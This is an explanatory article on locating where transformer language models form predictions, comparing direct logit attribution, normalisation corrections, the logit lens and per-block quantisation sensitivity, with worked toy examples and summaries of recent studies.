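# Locating where a transformer forms its predictions: per-block logit reconstruction and per-block quantisation sensitivity

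## Blocks, logits and rounding: the background

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The text passes through a stack of layers, here called blocks, before the model produces the probabilities. The blocks share the same general design but hold different learned numbers, called weights. GPT-3 has 96 blocks. Researchers who study the internals of such models want to know which blocks a particular prediction comes from, and engineers who compress models want to know which blocks they can store in fewer bits without spoiling the output. Each group has its own way of assigning a number to each block. Comparing those numbers requires understanding how the model computes a token's final score and how rounding changes the weights behind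 it.

### From a token to a score

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model, and uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model first splits the text into tokens (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four for "Colosseum" alone) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. It computes a prediction at every position, but the one of interest here is at the last token, "of", where a good model should favour "Rome".

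The vector at that position then passes through the blocks, each of which has an attention part and a feed-forward part, or MLP. The attention part computes a weighted mixture of information from this position and earlier ones. Causal masking prevents it from using later positions. Information about the Colosseum can reach the vector at "of" only through attention. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

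Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. The running vector has the name residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described blocks as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, a usage that has stuck. If $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding at the last position, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what the attention part and the MLP of block $l$ write there, then after all $L$ blocks the stream holds

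$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right).$$

Designs differ in small ways that do not change this sum. In the standard layout, described step by step in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), the MLP reads the stream after the attention part of the same block has added to it. In the equations that *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives for a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, the attention part and the MLP read the same vector.

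Two steps remain. A normalisation brings the last vector to a standard size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Then comes the unembedding, a matrix with one column $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's column:

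$$\text{logit}_t = \text{RMSNorm}(h^{(L)}) \cdot u_t, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}}.$$

The second formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Rome", 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Milan". The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 would give exactly the same result, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. The gap between two logits does have one. As Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write it out, the denominator of the softmax is common to all tokens and cancels when one subtracts one log-probability from another:

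$$\log P(\text{Rome}) - \log P(\text{Paris}) = \text{RMSNorm}(h^{(L)}) \cdot (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}).$$

The logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 2 here, which makes "Rome" about 7.4 times as probable as "Paris". This difference is linear in the normalised vector, but the probability of "Rome" is not, so most attempts to divide a prediction among blocks work with logits.

### What the sum leaves open

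The sum is exact for a single run of the model, but it does not predict what the model would output if one block were different. Every term is the output of a block that took its input from the stream, so every term depends nonlinearly on the terms before it. If someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream after block 10, the final vector will not be the old one plus $v$, because block 11 now receives a different input and writes something different, and so does every block above it. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* traces this to the nonlinear function inside the MLP, to the normalisation, and to attention, which also draws on other positions. It adds that one can write any network as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, even a network with no residual connections, by giving the last layer a weight of one and all the others zero.

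The final normalisation also ties the terms together, because its divisor depends on the whole vector. A block that writes at right angles to $u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$ adds nothing directly to the logit difference, but it can still lengthen the vector and so shrink the contributions of all the other blocks. Chlenski and colleagues treat this rescaling as a separate, indirect term. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside, which simplifies the algebra but means that the terms don't add up to a real model's logits.

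Some recent models do not obey the plain sum at all. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, widens the residual stream into several parallel copies, and a learned matrix mixes the copies at every layer:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The output of a layer $F_l$ then passes through all the later mixing matrices $B$, so it no longer enters the final vector with a weight of one, and the weights vary with the input. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead uses "attention residuals", which retrieve earlier outputs selectively rather than accumulating them uniformly, according to Kimi (2026). In the formula given in *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to each layer is an average of all earlier outputs with softmax weights, whereas an ordinary transformer gives every earlier layer the same weight. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, contrasts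 the wider residual path in DeepSeek's model with the connections across layers in Moonshot's. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods implicitly assume a single stream. Anyone who applies the sum to these newer designs has to amend it first.

### Rounding the weights

A model's weights are the learned numbers in its matrices, and developers commonly store them with 16 bits each. Quantisation means storing them with fewer bits by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ such values, so 4 bits give 16.

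The simplest method is round-to-nearest. In the version that Kogan (2025), in *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?*, describes, one takes a group of weights, finds the largest in absolute size, and computes a scale

$$S = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{\,b-1} - 0.5}.$$

One then divides every weight by $S$, rounds to the nearest whole number, and cuts off anything outside the permitted range, which at 4 bits runs from −8 to 7. The computer stores the whole numbers and the scale, and multiplies them together again when it needs the weights. For five weights whose largest is 0.75, the scale at 4 bits is 0.75 / 7.5 = 0.1:

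| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored code | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| 0.48 | 4.8 | 5 | 0.50 | +0.02 |

The first weight rounds to 8, which is out of range, so it becomes 7. One large weight can increase the rounding error across a whole group. If the 0.75 were 3.0, the scale would rise to 0.4, 0.11 and −0.04 would both round to 0, and −0.32 would come back as −0.40. Engineers limit this error by giving each small group of weights, commonly 128, its own scale. For weights that do not centre on zero, an asymmetric variant shifts the codes by an offset called the zero point.

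The effect of a rounding error depends on the input that the weight multiplies. If all five inputs to the weights above equal 1, the exact output is 0.98 and the rounded one is 1.00. The difference is negligible, partly because the errors cancel. If the fourth input is 20 instead, the exact output drops to 0.22 and the rounded one stays at 1.00. Round-to-nearest uses only the weights, not the inputs.

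Other methods run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and record the inputs that each matrix receives. Most of them then work through the matrices one at a time, choosing rounded weights that keep each matrix's output on those inputs close to the original (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *QDA*). GPTQ rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel the error made so far (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022, *GPTQ*). AWQ protects the weights that meet large inputs by enlarging them before rounding, then scales the inputs down to compensate (*Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models*, 2026). Both usually do less damage than round-to-nearest at the same number of bits. However, they make it harder to locate a prediction, because the damage to a block now depends on the calibration text as well as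 on the block. Kogan also mentions the risk of fitting the rounding too closely to that text.

W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, which are the vectors the model computes as it runs. W4A8 also rounds the activations to 8 bits, which adds errors that vary with the input. Some models are already adapted to rounding when they are released. For example, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the usual comparison between a 16-bit original and a 4-bit copy is much less meaningful for that model.

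### Measuring how far the output has moved

After rounding, one needs a measure of how much the model's predictions have changed. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the same tokens. With $p$ for the original model and $q$ for the rounded one,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and rounding changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.4), or about 0.023 with natural logarithms. Researchers average it over many positions. Li and colleagues do so on texts that the original model wrote. To save storage, they keep only the original model's 128 most likely tokens at each position and merge the rest into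 one. This merging can lower the divergence but never raise it.

Perplexity needs no original model, only a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better. Engineers compare perplexity before and after rounding, commonly on a collection of Wikipedia articles.

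Rounding can improve the perplexity at a position while increasing the KL divergence. In the three-token example, this happens if the text continues with the token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.4. Over a long text, such gains and losses partly cancel in the perplexity, but not in the KL divergence, which is never negative. KL divergence is therefore better for measuring whether rounding a block has changed the model's predictions, as opposed to making them worse.

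### Three meanings of "where"

A claim that a prediction "forms in block 20" can mean that block 20 writes the score, that the score depends on block 20, or that the answer first becomes readable there. These can be three different blocks, as a made-up three-block model shows. The score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", ignoring normalisation. The embedding alone gives a score of −1, which favours "Paris". Block 1 leaves the score unchanged but writes a marker for the Colosseum in another direction of the residual stream. If the marker is present, block 2 adds 2 to the score and block 3 adds 3; otherwise they add nothing.

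| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the block itself adds to the score | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Fall in the final score if the block is removed | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Score after the block | −1 | 1 | 4 |

In the same model, on the same prompt, block 3 writes most of the answer, "Rome" first overtakes "Paris" after block 2, and the answer depends most on block 1, because none of the later steps happen without the marker.

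McGrath and colleagues use terms from causal inference to describe the difference between writing and dependence. A block's direct effect is what it adds to the logit by itself. Its total effect is the change in the logit when one alters the block and lets all later blocks respond. The indirect effect is the part that travels through later blocks, which is all 5 points for block 1. Readability is different from these effects and concerns the state of the stream at a given depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) is explicit that it measures how close the stream is to a state from which one can read the answer directly, and leaves aside what later blocks would make of that state. In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) likewise asks by which layer a prediction is readable and accepts that the method ignores whatever a layer does through the blocks above it. Nguyen then refers readers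 who want a layer's total effect to methods that split the logit by component. This is a mistake by McGrath and colleagues' definitions, because such a split gives only the direct effect.

Per-block logit reconstruction, which researchers call direct logit attribution, splits the final logit into the amounts that the embedding and each block contributed by writing to the residual stream. Per-block quantisation sensitivity measures how much the model depends on the exact values of one block's weights. Researchers round those weights, leave the other blocks at full precision, and record the KL divergence or the rise in perplexity. This does not measure the effect of removing the block. Neither method gives the depth at which the answer becomes readable. For that, researchers use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model.

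## Splitting the final logit into one contribution per block

The last residual vector of a transformer is a sum, and the unembedding computes each logit as a dot product with it. If nothing came between them, the logit would split into one number per block, because the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) write out this split in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, with a term for each attention part, each MLP and the embedding. Real models apply a final normalisation before the unembedding, and direct logit attribution handles this by holding the denominator fixed.

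### The calculation

One runs the model once on the prompt and stores what the embedding, each attention part and each MLP wrote at the position that makes the prediction. From the final vector one computes the root mean square, $\rho = \text{rms}(h^{(L)})$, and treats it as a constant from then on. One then multiplies each stored vector, entry by entry, by the learned factors $\gamma$ of the final normalisation, divides by $\rho$, and takes the dot product with the unembedding vector of the token:

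$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{(\gamma \odot h^{(0)})\cdot u_t}{\rho} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\frac{(\gamma \odot a^{(l)})\cdot u_t}{\rho} + \frac{(\gamma \odot m^{(l)})\cdot u_t}{\rho}\right].$$

The square bracket is the direct contribution of block $l$. As *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out, treating the denominator as a constant makes the normalisation linear without changing the result, since $\rho$ is the number the model divided by on this run. For LayerNorm, one also subtracts each stored vector's mean from it, and the learned bias adds a term that belongs to no block. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that one can fold the mean subtraction, the factors and the bias into the neighbouring matrices, leaving only the division nonlinear.

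The terms must add up to the logit the model computed, so comparing the two is an easy way to check the code. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, ran this check with every experiment, in 32-bit arithmetic. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a mean gap of 0.045 nats on Qwen3-4B and 0.048 on SmolLM3-3B. (A difference of one nat between two logits makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as the other.) They ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, which probably explains the gap. The check catches errors such as a forgotten bias or a normalisation applied twice, but it can't catch a wrong interpretation, because the terms add up whatever the blocks are doing. Gao and Gao call the split an accounting identity and use other experiments to test whether the components they name cause the model's behaviour.

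In some models the check fails even when the code is correct. The two Gemma-4 models that He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined in *Sparse Readout Prism* apply a softcap, a nonlinear function, to the scores after the unembedding. The models' logits are therefore not linear in the final vector, and the paper excludes both models from its comparison of methods. One can still split the pre-softcap score.

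### Why researchers split a difference

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a block raises the logit of "Rome" by 6 and every other logit by 5.5. Its contribution to the logit of "Rome" may well be the largest in the model, but it barely favours "Rome" over the other tokens. Using $u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$ in place of $u_t$ removes the common 5.5 and leaves 0.5.

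The choice of rival also determines what the split measures, so a different rival would give different numbers for the same prompt and blocks. Ferrando and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the words "A report about the Impressionists". As the next word, the model assigned 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have", a logit difference of 3.1. The contributions to the logit of "has" mix whatever favours a verb here with whatever favours the singular. In the difference between "has" and "have", most of what favours a verb cancels. Ferrando and colleagues then divided each attention part's contribution among the words it drew on. They found that models generally changed such differences most in the blocks that drew on the word that determines the correct grammatical form. In one agreement example in GPT-2 XL, the large changes came in layers 28, 35 and 40.

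He et al. show the same cancellation by splitting the unembedding vector instead of the residual vector. They write each token's unembedding vector as the sum of an average over the vocabulary, a combination of learned features, and a remainder. The average contributes equally to every logit, so it cancels out of any difference between logits. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect". The features accounted for 20.43 of this difference and the remainder for −0.06, and the leading features concerned software defects. This split identifies the kind of meaning behind a score, regardless of which blocks produced it.

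### A toy model

A model whose residual stream has two numbers, $(a, b)$, is small enough to follow by hand. The score is $b$, which stands for a logit difference, and the model has no normalisation yet. The embedding is $(1, 0)$. Block 1 adds 2 to $a$, block 2 adds 1.5 times the current $a$ to $b$, and block 3 adds −0.5 to $b$.

| | Writes | Stream afterwards | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
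| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Block 1 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| Block 2 | (0, 4.5) | (3, 4.5) | 4.5 |
| Block 3 | (0, −0.5) | (3, 4) | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

A block that directly lowers the answer's logit has a negative contribution. Block 1's contribution is zero because it writes nothing to $b$, but without it block 2 would have written only 1.5. Block 1 adds 3 points indirectly through block 2, and the split counts them as part of block 2's contribution.

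### What the fixed denominator gets wrong

If the toy model divides its final vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, before reading $b$, the score becomes 0.8 and the contributions become 0, 0, 0.9 and −0.1, which still sum to the score. (RMSNorm does the same division up to a constant factor.) If a fourth block then writes (3, 4), it doubles the vector, but the normalisation undoes the doubling and the score stays at 0.8. Direct logit attribution nevertheless gives the new block a contribution of 0.4 and halves the contributions of blocks 2 and 3.

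The method can also miss an influence. In the three-block version, it assigns block 1 a contribution of zero. Subtracting block 1's output, (2, 0), from the final vector leaves (1, 4), and normalising again raises the score to 0.97. Block 1 had therefore lowered the score by 0.17 by lengthening the vector.

Baroni and colleagues define the direct effect of a component by this kind of removal. With $r$ for the final residual vector and $c$ for the component's output,

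$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r)\cdot W_U - \text{LN}(r - c)\cdot W_U,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. They therefore count the rescaling as part of the direct effect. To see how far direct logit attribution strays from this quantity, they computed both for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. (An attention part consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each write their own vector.) The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then took the normalisation out of the model. They replaced one layer's varying denominator with a fixed average, trained the model briefly so that it could adapt, and went on to the next layer. In the resulting model the discrepancy was zero, as the algebra requires. In a control model that had the same training but kept its normalisation,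 it was 58%.

The older paper *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) gives some reassurance about the average error of 49%. It studies how GPT-2 completes year ranges, and compares the projections of individual components on the unembedding with direct effects measured by intervention. The two sets of results differed only in magnitude. Both findings can be true, because the largest contributors can remain the largest despite the error. A study of which components push towards the answer may therefore still be valid, but a claim that one block supplies 40% of a logit difference is much more likely to be wrong.

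Splitting the logit difference with a fixed denominator would also rank some neurons in the last MLP too low. These neurons write large vectors that affect all logits about equally, so their contribution to any logit difference is close to zero, which would put them near the bottom of the ranking. But they also lengthen the final vector, which increases the denominator, shrinks every logit difference and makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the model's loss rose. The same replacement had no effect in the version without normalisation, which was also overconfident.

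### Averaging the direction along the path

One possible remedy is to project the stored vectors onto a different direction. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) works this out for VideoMamba, a video classifier. VideoMamba is a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. Its blocks still add to a residual stream, which is normalised before classification, so the algebra of the last step is the same as in a language transformer.

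The normalised score $g$ depends on the stream's direction but not its length, so its gradient is only the part of the readout direction perpendicular to the stream. If the parallel part is included, a block can be credited for simply lengthening the stream. Trędowicz and colleagues found that the parallel part made up 32–44% of the readout direction over the range of scores they observed. By their formula, its length is the size of the score divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. Within one model, splitting a logit difference of 2 therefore involves a tenth as much of this spurious direction as splitting a raw logit of 20, which is another reason to prefer differences. Their percentages come from class scores in a video model, and there is no reason to assume the same percentages hold for language models.

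Simply using the gradient at the final vector doesn't work, because a gradient is only accurate for small changes and blocks make large ones. The median block moved the stream by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from the stream before the block to the stream after it. If block $l$ writes $w^{(l)}$, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

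$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla g\big(h^{(l-1)} + s\,w^{(l)}\big)\,ds\right)\cdot w^{(l)} = g(h^{(l)}) - g(h^{(l-1)}).$$

Adding these terms over all blocks cancels every intermediate value and leaves the final score minus the score of the embedding. Trędowicz and colleagues confirmed this numerically to within about one part in a million. Terms computed with the gradient at the final vector recovered only 24–35% of the plain sum.

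The toy model with normalisation allows a comparison of all four ways of counting:

| | Fixed denominator | Removed, then normalised again | Gradient at the end | Averaged along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Block 1 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Block 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Block 3 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.80 |

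All four methods rank block 2 first, but only the fixed denominator and the path average reproduce the score of 0.8. With the final gradient, the terms including the embedding always sum to zero, because that gradient is perpendicular to the whole vector. The path average corrects the contribution of block 3, whose −0.5 also shortens the vector and so lowers the score by less than the fixed denominator gives. It assigns block 1 zero because $b$ was still zero when block 1 wrote, so lengthening the stream left the score at zero. Unlike the fixed denominator, the path average therefore depends on the order in which the blocks write.

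Trędowicz and colleagues tested whether the path average identifies the regions of a clip that matter to the prediction better than the fixed direction does. They ranked regions by contribution, then measured how well the model's prediction recovered when they restored the top regions first, minus how well it survived when they removed those regions first. When they ranked regions of space and time together, this difference rose from 0.414 with the fixed direction to 0.452 with the path average on the Kinetics-400 dataset, and from 0.373 to 0.390 on Something-Something V2. When they ranked whole frames on Something-Something V2, the fixed direction did marginally better, 0.156 against 0.154. The gains are modest, given that the part removed was as large as 32–44% of the direction. READ also shares the main restriction of direct logit attribution, since it carries each block's output straight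 to the end as if later blocks did not transform it.

Removing a component usually shortens the final vector, and the normalisation then enlarges everything that remains, which partly hides the loss. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) therefore freezes the normalisation's denominator, so that the measured contribution of a component excludes this rescaling. *AtP* (2024) compares a frozen denominator with an ordinary linear approximation for predicting the effect of replacing one activation with another. Freezing gives the smaller error when the two vectors have the same length, and generally also when they point in quite different directions (a cosine below one half), but it mostly gives the larger error when the replacement is close to the original.

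### Splitting the probability

Nguyen's IG-Lens splits a token's probability, which is what users of a model see, instead of its logit. It applies the same integral as READ to a function that includes the softmax. The contributions add up to the final probability minus the probability computed from a starting vector, which Nguyen sets to the average over all positions in the text.

By the theorem above, a block's contribution is the probability read from the stream after the block minus the probability read before it. Nguyen's default procedure computes only this difference, so it needs no gradient. Apart from the choice of starting vector, the contributions are therefore the changes in the logit lens readout from one block to the next. READ, however, needs the integral because it uses the averaged direction to divide each block's contribution among the video's tokens.

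In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of Vietnam. The tokeniser splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". The last of the 16 layers adds 0.59 to the probability of "anoi", and the two before it add 0.19 and 0.18. The probability of the word "capital" in the same answer reaches 0.96 by layer 12, and layer 14 lowers it by 0.08. Nguyen evaluated only some of the layers, so each figure includes all the change since the previous selected layer, and the figure for layer 12 covers everything up to that layer.

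When contributions are measured in probability, a block's share depends on what earlier blocks wrote. With two tokens, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 lifts the first token's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 6 lifts the probability from 0.982 to 0.998, a gain of only 0.016. In the toy model without normalisation, with $b$ as the logit difference between two tokens, block 2 contributes 0.489 to the probability and block 3 contributes −0.007. Block 3 therefore cancels a seventieth of block 2's contribution in probability, but a ninth of it in logits. Splitting the probability is useful for finding when the model became confident, but the logit is better for comparing the sizes of two blocks' effects. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a prediction backwards through the network, stops at the logit because the gradient of the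 softmax vanishes when the model is confident.

Nguyen has checked that the terms add up to the final logit, but has only planned the test of whether they show more than where a prediction becomes readable. The test would disable the layer at which a prediction appears and measure whether the prediction's probability falls more than when other layers are disabled.

### Attention against MLP

Because the terms for the attention part and the MLP of a block are separate, one can ask which of the two pushes a prediction. Rana did so for a familiar failure. Someone asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a question with an obvious one-word answer, adds "Do not use the word" followed by that answer, and the model gives it anyway. Rana built 2,500 such prompts and looked most closely at those where the model, without the ban, would give the word with a probability of at least 0.8. The model obeyed the ban on 465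 of these and broke it on 438. In the last of its 28 blocks, the average contributions to the logit of the forbidden word were:

| | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Ban obeyed | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Ban broken | −0.8 | +12.4 |

In both groups, attention lowers the forbidden word's logit and the MLP raises it. The groups differ by 0.4 in the attention term and by about 2.8 in the MLP term. Without the ban, the two groups' contributions were nearly identical, so the difference arises from how the model handles the instruction.

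There are two reasons for caution. First, Rana split the logit of a single token rather than a difference between logits, so part of the +12.4 may have raised every other token as well. Second, Rana's causal check tested attention more directly than the MLP. Rana copied internal vectors from a run without the ban into a run with it. Copying the output of one attention part changed the probability of the word by at most 0.10. Copying the whole residual vector after the second-to-last block raised it by 0.24 in the prompts where the model had obeyed, so the late residual stream clearly carries the effect of the instruction. But Rana did not copy the output of an MLP by itself, so only the attribution supports the MLP's larger role.

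### A full application: in-context learning

Gao and Gao applied the method to every attention head and every MLP of a model and set the results beside a large number of interventions. Their prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar" that stands for one of two classes, for example pleasant and unpleasant experiences. The model has to label one more sentence. The score is the logit of the right label $y$ minus that of the other label $y'$, and the formula is the one above with the difference built into the readout direction:

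$$\text{logit}_y - \text{logit}_{y'} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w\cdot e + \sum_i w\cdot a_i + \sum_l w\cdot m_l\Big), \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'}).$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $a_i$ is the output of attention head $i$, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in block $l$. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 blocks, numbered 0 to 35. The right-hand column shows how much each contribution changed when the prompt was replaced with a matched one with the class flipped, which should reverse the answer. The row for everything else was calculated by subtraction.

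| | Original prompt (nats) | Change under the class flip (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, blocks 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention, blocks 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Logit difference | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Attention in the last six blocks contributes almost all of the answer's logit. The late MLPs contribute in the opposite direction and also counteract the change under the flip. Gao and Gao interpret them as a prior towards the label the model has seen most often. No single head contributes more than 0.2 nats. Fourteen heads account for half of the change under the flip, and 46 account for 80% of it. In SmolLM3-3B, eight heads account for half and 45 for 80%.

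Gao and Gao concluded from their interventions that the answer originates before blocks 30–35, where the table alone would place the prediction. In their account, heads in blocks 21–29 compare the new sentence with the earlier ones and collect the labels of those that match. Heads in the last six blocks then read these labels and turn them into logits. On a similar set of prompts, copying the outputs of twenty of the earlier heads from a flipped prompt into an ordinary one reproduced about 60% of the effect of the flip. The table attributes only 27% of the change to all attention in blocks 21–29. Their explanation is that the split assigns each nat to the component that wrote it last, whereas the copying experiments trace it back to where it originated. Janiak et al., in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, also found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently erase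 what earlier heads wrote, which makes the earlier heads' contributions misleading.

Gao and Gao also used the contributions to predict that disabling the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last blocks would lower the logit difference of 0.68 by 0.3 to 0.5. It fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. They count this as weak support, but the evidence seems weaker than that.

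Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind, with better results, in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They looked for the heads that models use to answer a question from a passage in a long text when the answer requires understanding the passage, not just copying from it. They scored each head by how much it contributed to the answer from positions inside the passage, minus its contribution from an equal length of text elsewhere. They then took the 50 highest-scoring heads of Qwen3-8B and replaced the query vector, which helps determine where a head attends, with a fixed average. The heads still read from the text, but their queries no longer varied with the question. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to zero. When they instead chose 50 heads using the strongest earlier method they tried,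 which ranks heads by whether they attend to the token that the model then produces, the overlap was still 0.292.

This result could be circular, since disabling heads that write towards the answer must lower the answer's logit. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that wrote strongly towards the answer from positions outside the passage, and the answers hardly got worse. The model therefore doesn't necessarily need a head that makes a large direct contribution, and the ranking works because of the contrast between positions as well as the contributions themselves. In Gemma-3-27B, however, a ranking that applied the same contrast to attention weights alone was better at finding heads the model needed. Disabling twenty of those heads reduced the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the ranking by contribution.

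Most of the high-scoring heads in the Qwen3 models and in Gemma-3-27B lay in late blocks. Gema and colleagues considered whether the method itself causes this, because the direct path from a block to the output approximates the block's effect better near the end of the model. They checked with activation patching in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The ten most important heads by that measure also lay in late blocks, but only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were among the top ten by direct contribution.

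## Reading the prediction after each block

Direct logit attribution gives one number per block. The running total of these numbers, starting from the first block, is roughly what the model would output if it stopped early. To compute that early output properly, one applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after block $k$, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Doing this after each block gives a running readout of the prediction, the simplest kind of which is the logit lens.

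Researchers record the rank of the model's eventual answer among all tokens, the answer's probability, or the KL divergence between the readout and the final output. The choice affects where a prediction seems to form. An answer that rises from rank 20,000 to rank 5 can still have a probability close to zero, so the prediction seems to form at an earlier block when measured by rank than by probability. KL divergence covers the whole distribution, including tokens unrelated to the answer.

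### Successive readouts and direct contributions

Take the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and write $d = \gamma \odot (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}})$ for the direction that determines it. If $\rho_k$ is the root mean square of the stream after block $k$, the readout at that depth is $s_k = d \cdot h^{(k)} / \rho_k$. Dividing by the final value $\rho_L$ at every depth would make the change from one readout to the next exactly equal to the block's direct contribution, $c_k$. The logit lens recomputes the normalisation each time, so the change is

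$$s_k - s_{k-1} = \frac{\rho_L}{\rho_k}\,c_k \;-\; \left(1 - \frac{\rho_{k-1}}{\rho_k}\right)s_{k-1}.$$

The first term is the direct contribution, rescaled to the length of the stream at that depth. If the stream ends up ten times as long as it was after block 2, whatever block 2 wrote counts ten times as much in the readout after block 2 as it does in the final logit. The second term arises because the block changes the length of the stream, which rescales the score from before the block. Suppose the logit difference is 6 after block 19, and block 20 lengthens the stream by a fifth without writing anything along $d$. The readout drops to 5, although the block's direct contribution is zero. A dip in a logit lens plot is therefore weak evidence that a block wrote against the answer.

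For the toy model with normalisation, these changes are the path averages in the earlier table. They are 0.83 for block 2 and −0.03 for block 3, compared with direct contributions of 0.90 and −0.10.

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, using the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks. Readouts from the early blocks were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses of the right part of speech, and readouts improved fairly smoothly with depth. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top guess was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". By the middle of the model, the final prediction was usually near the top of the ranking.

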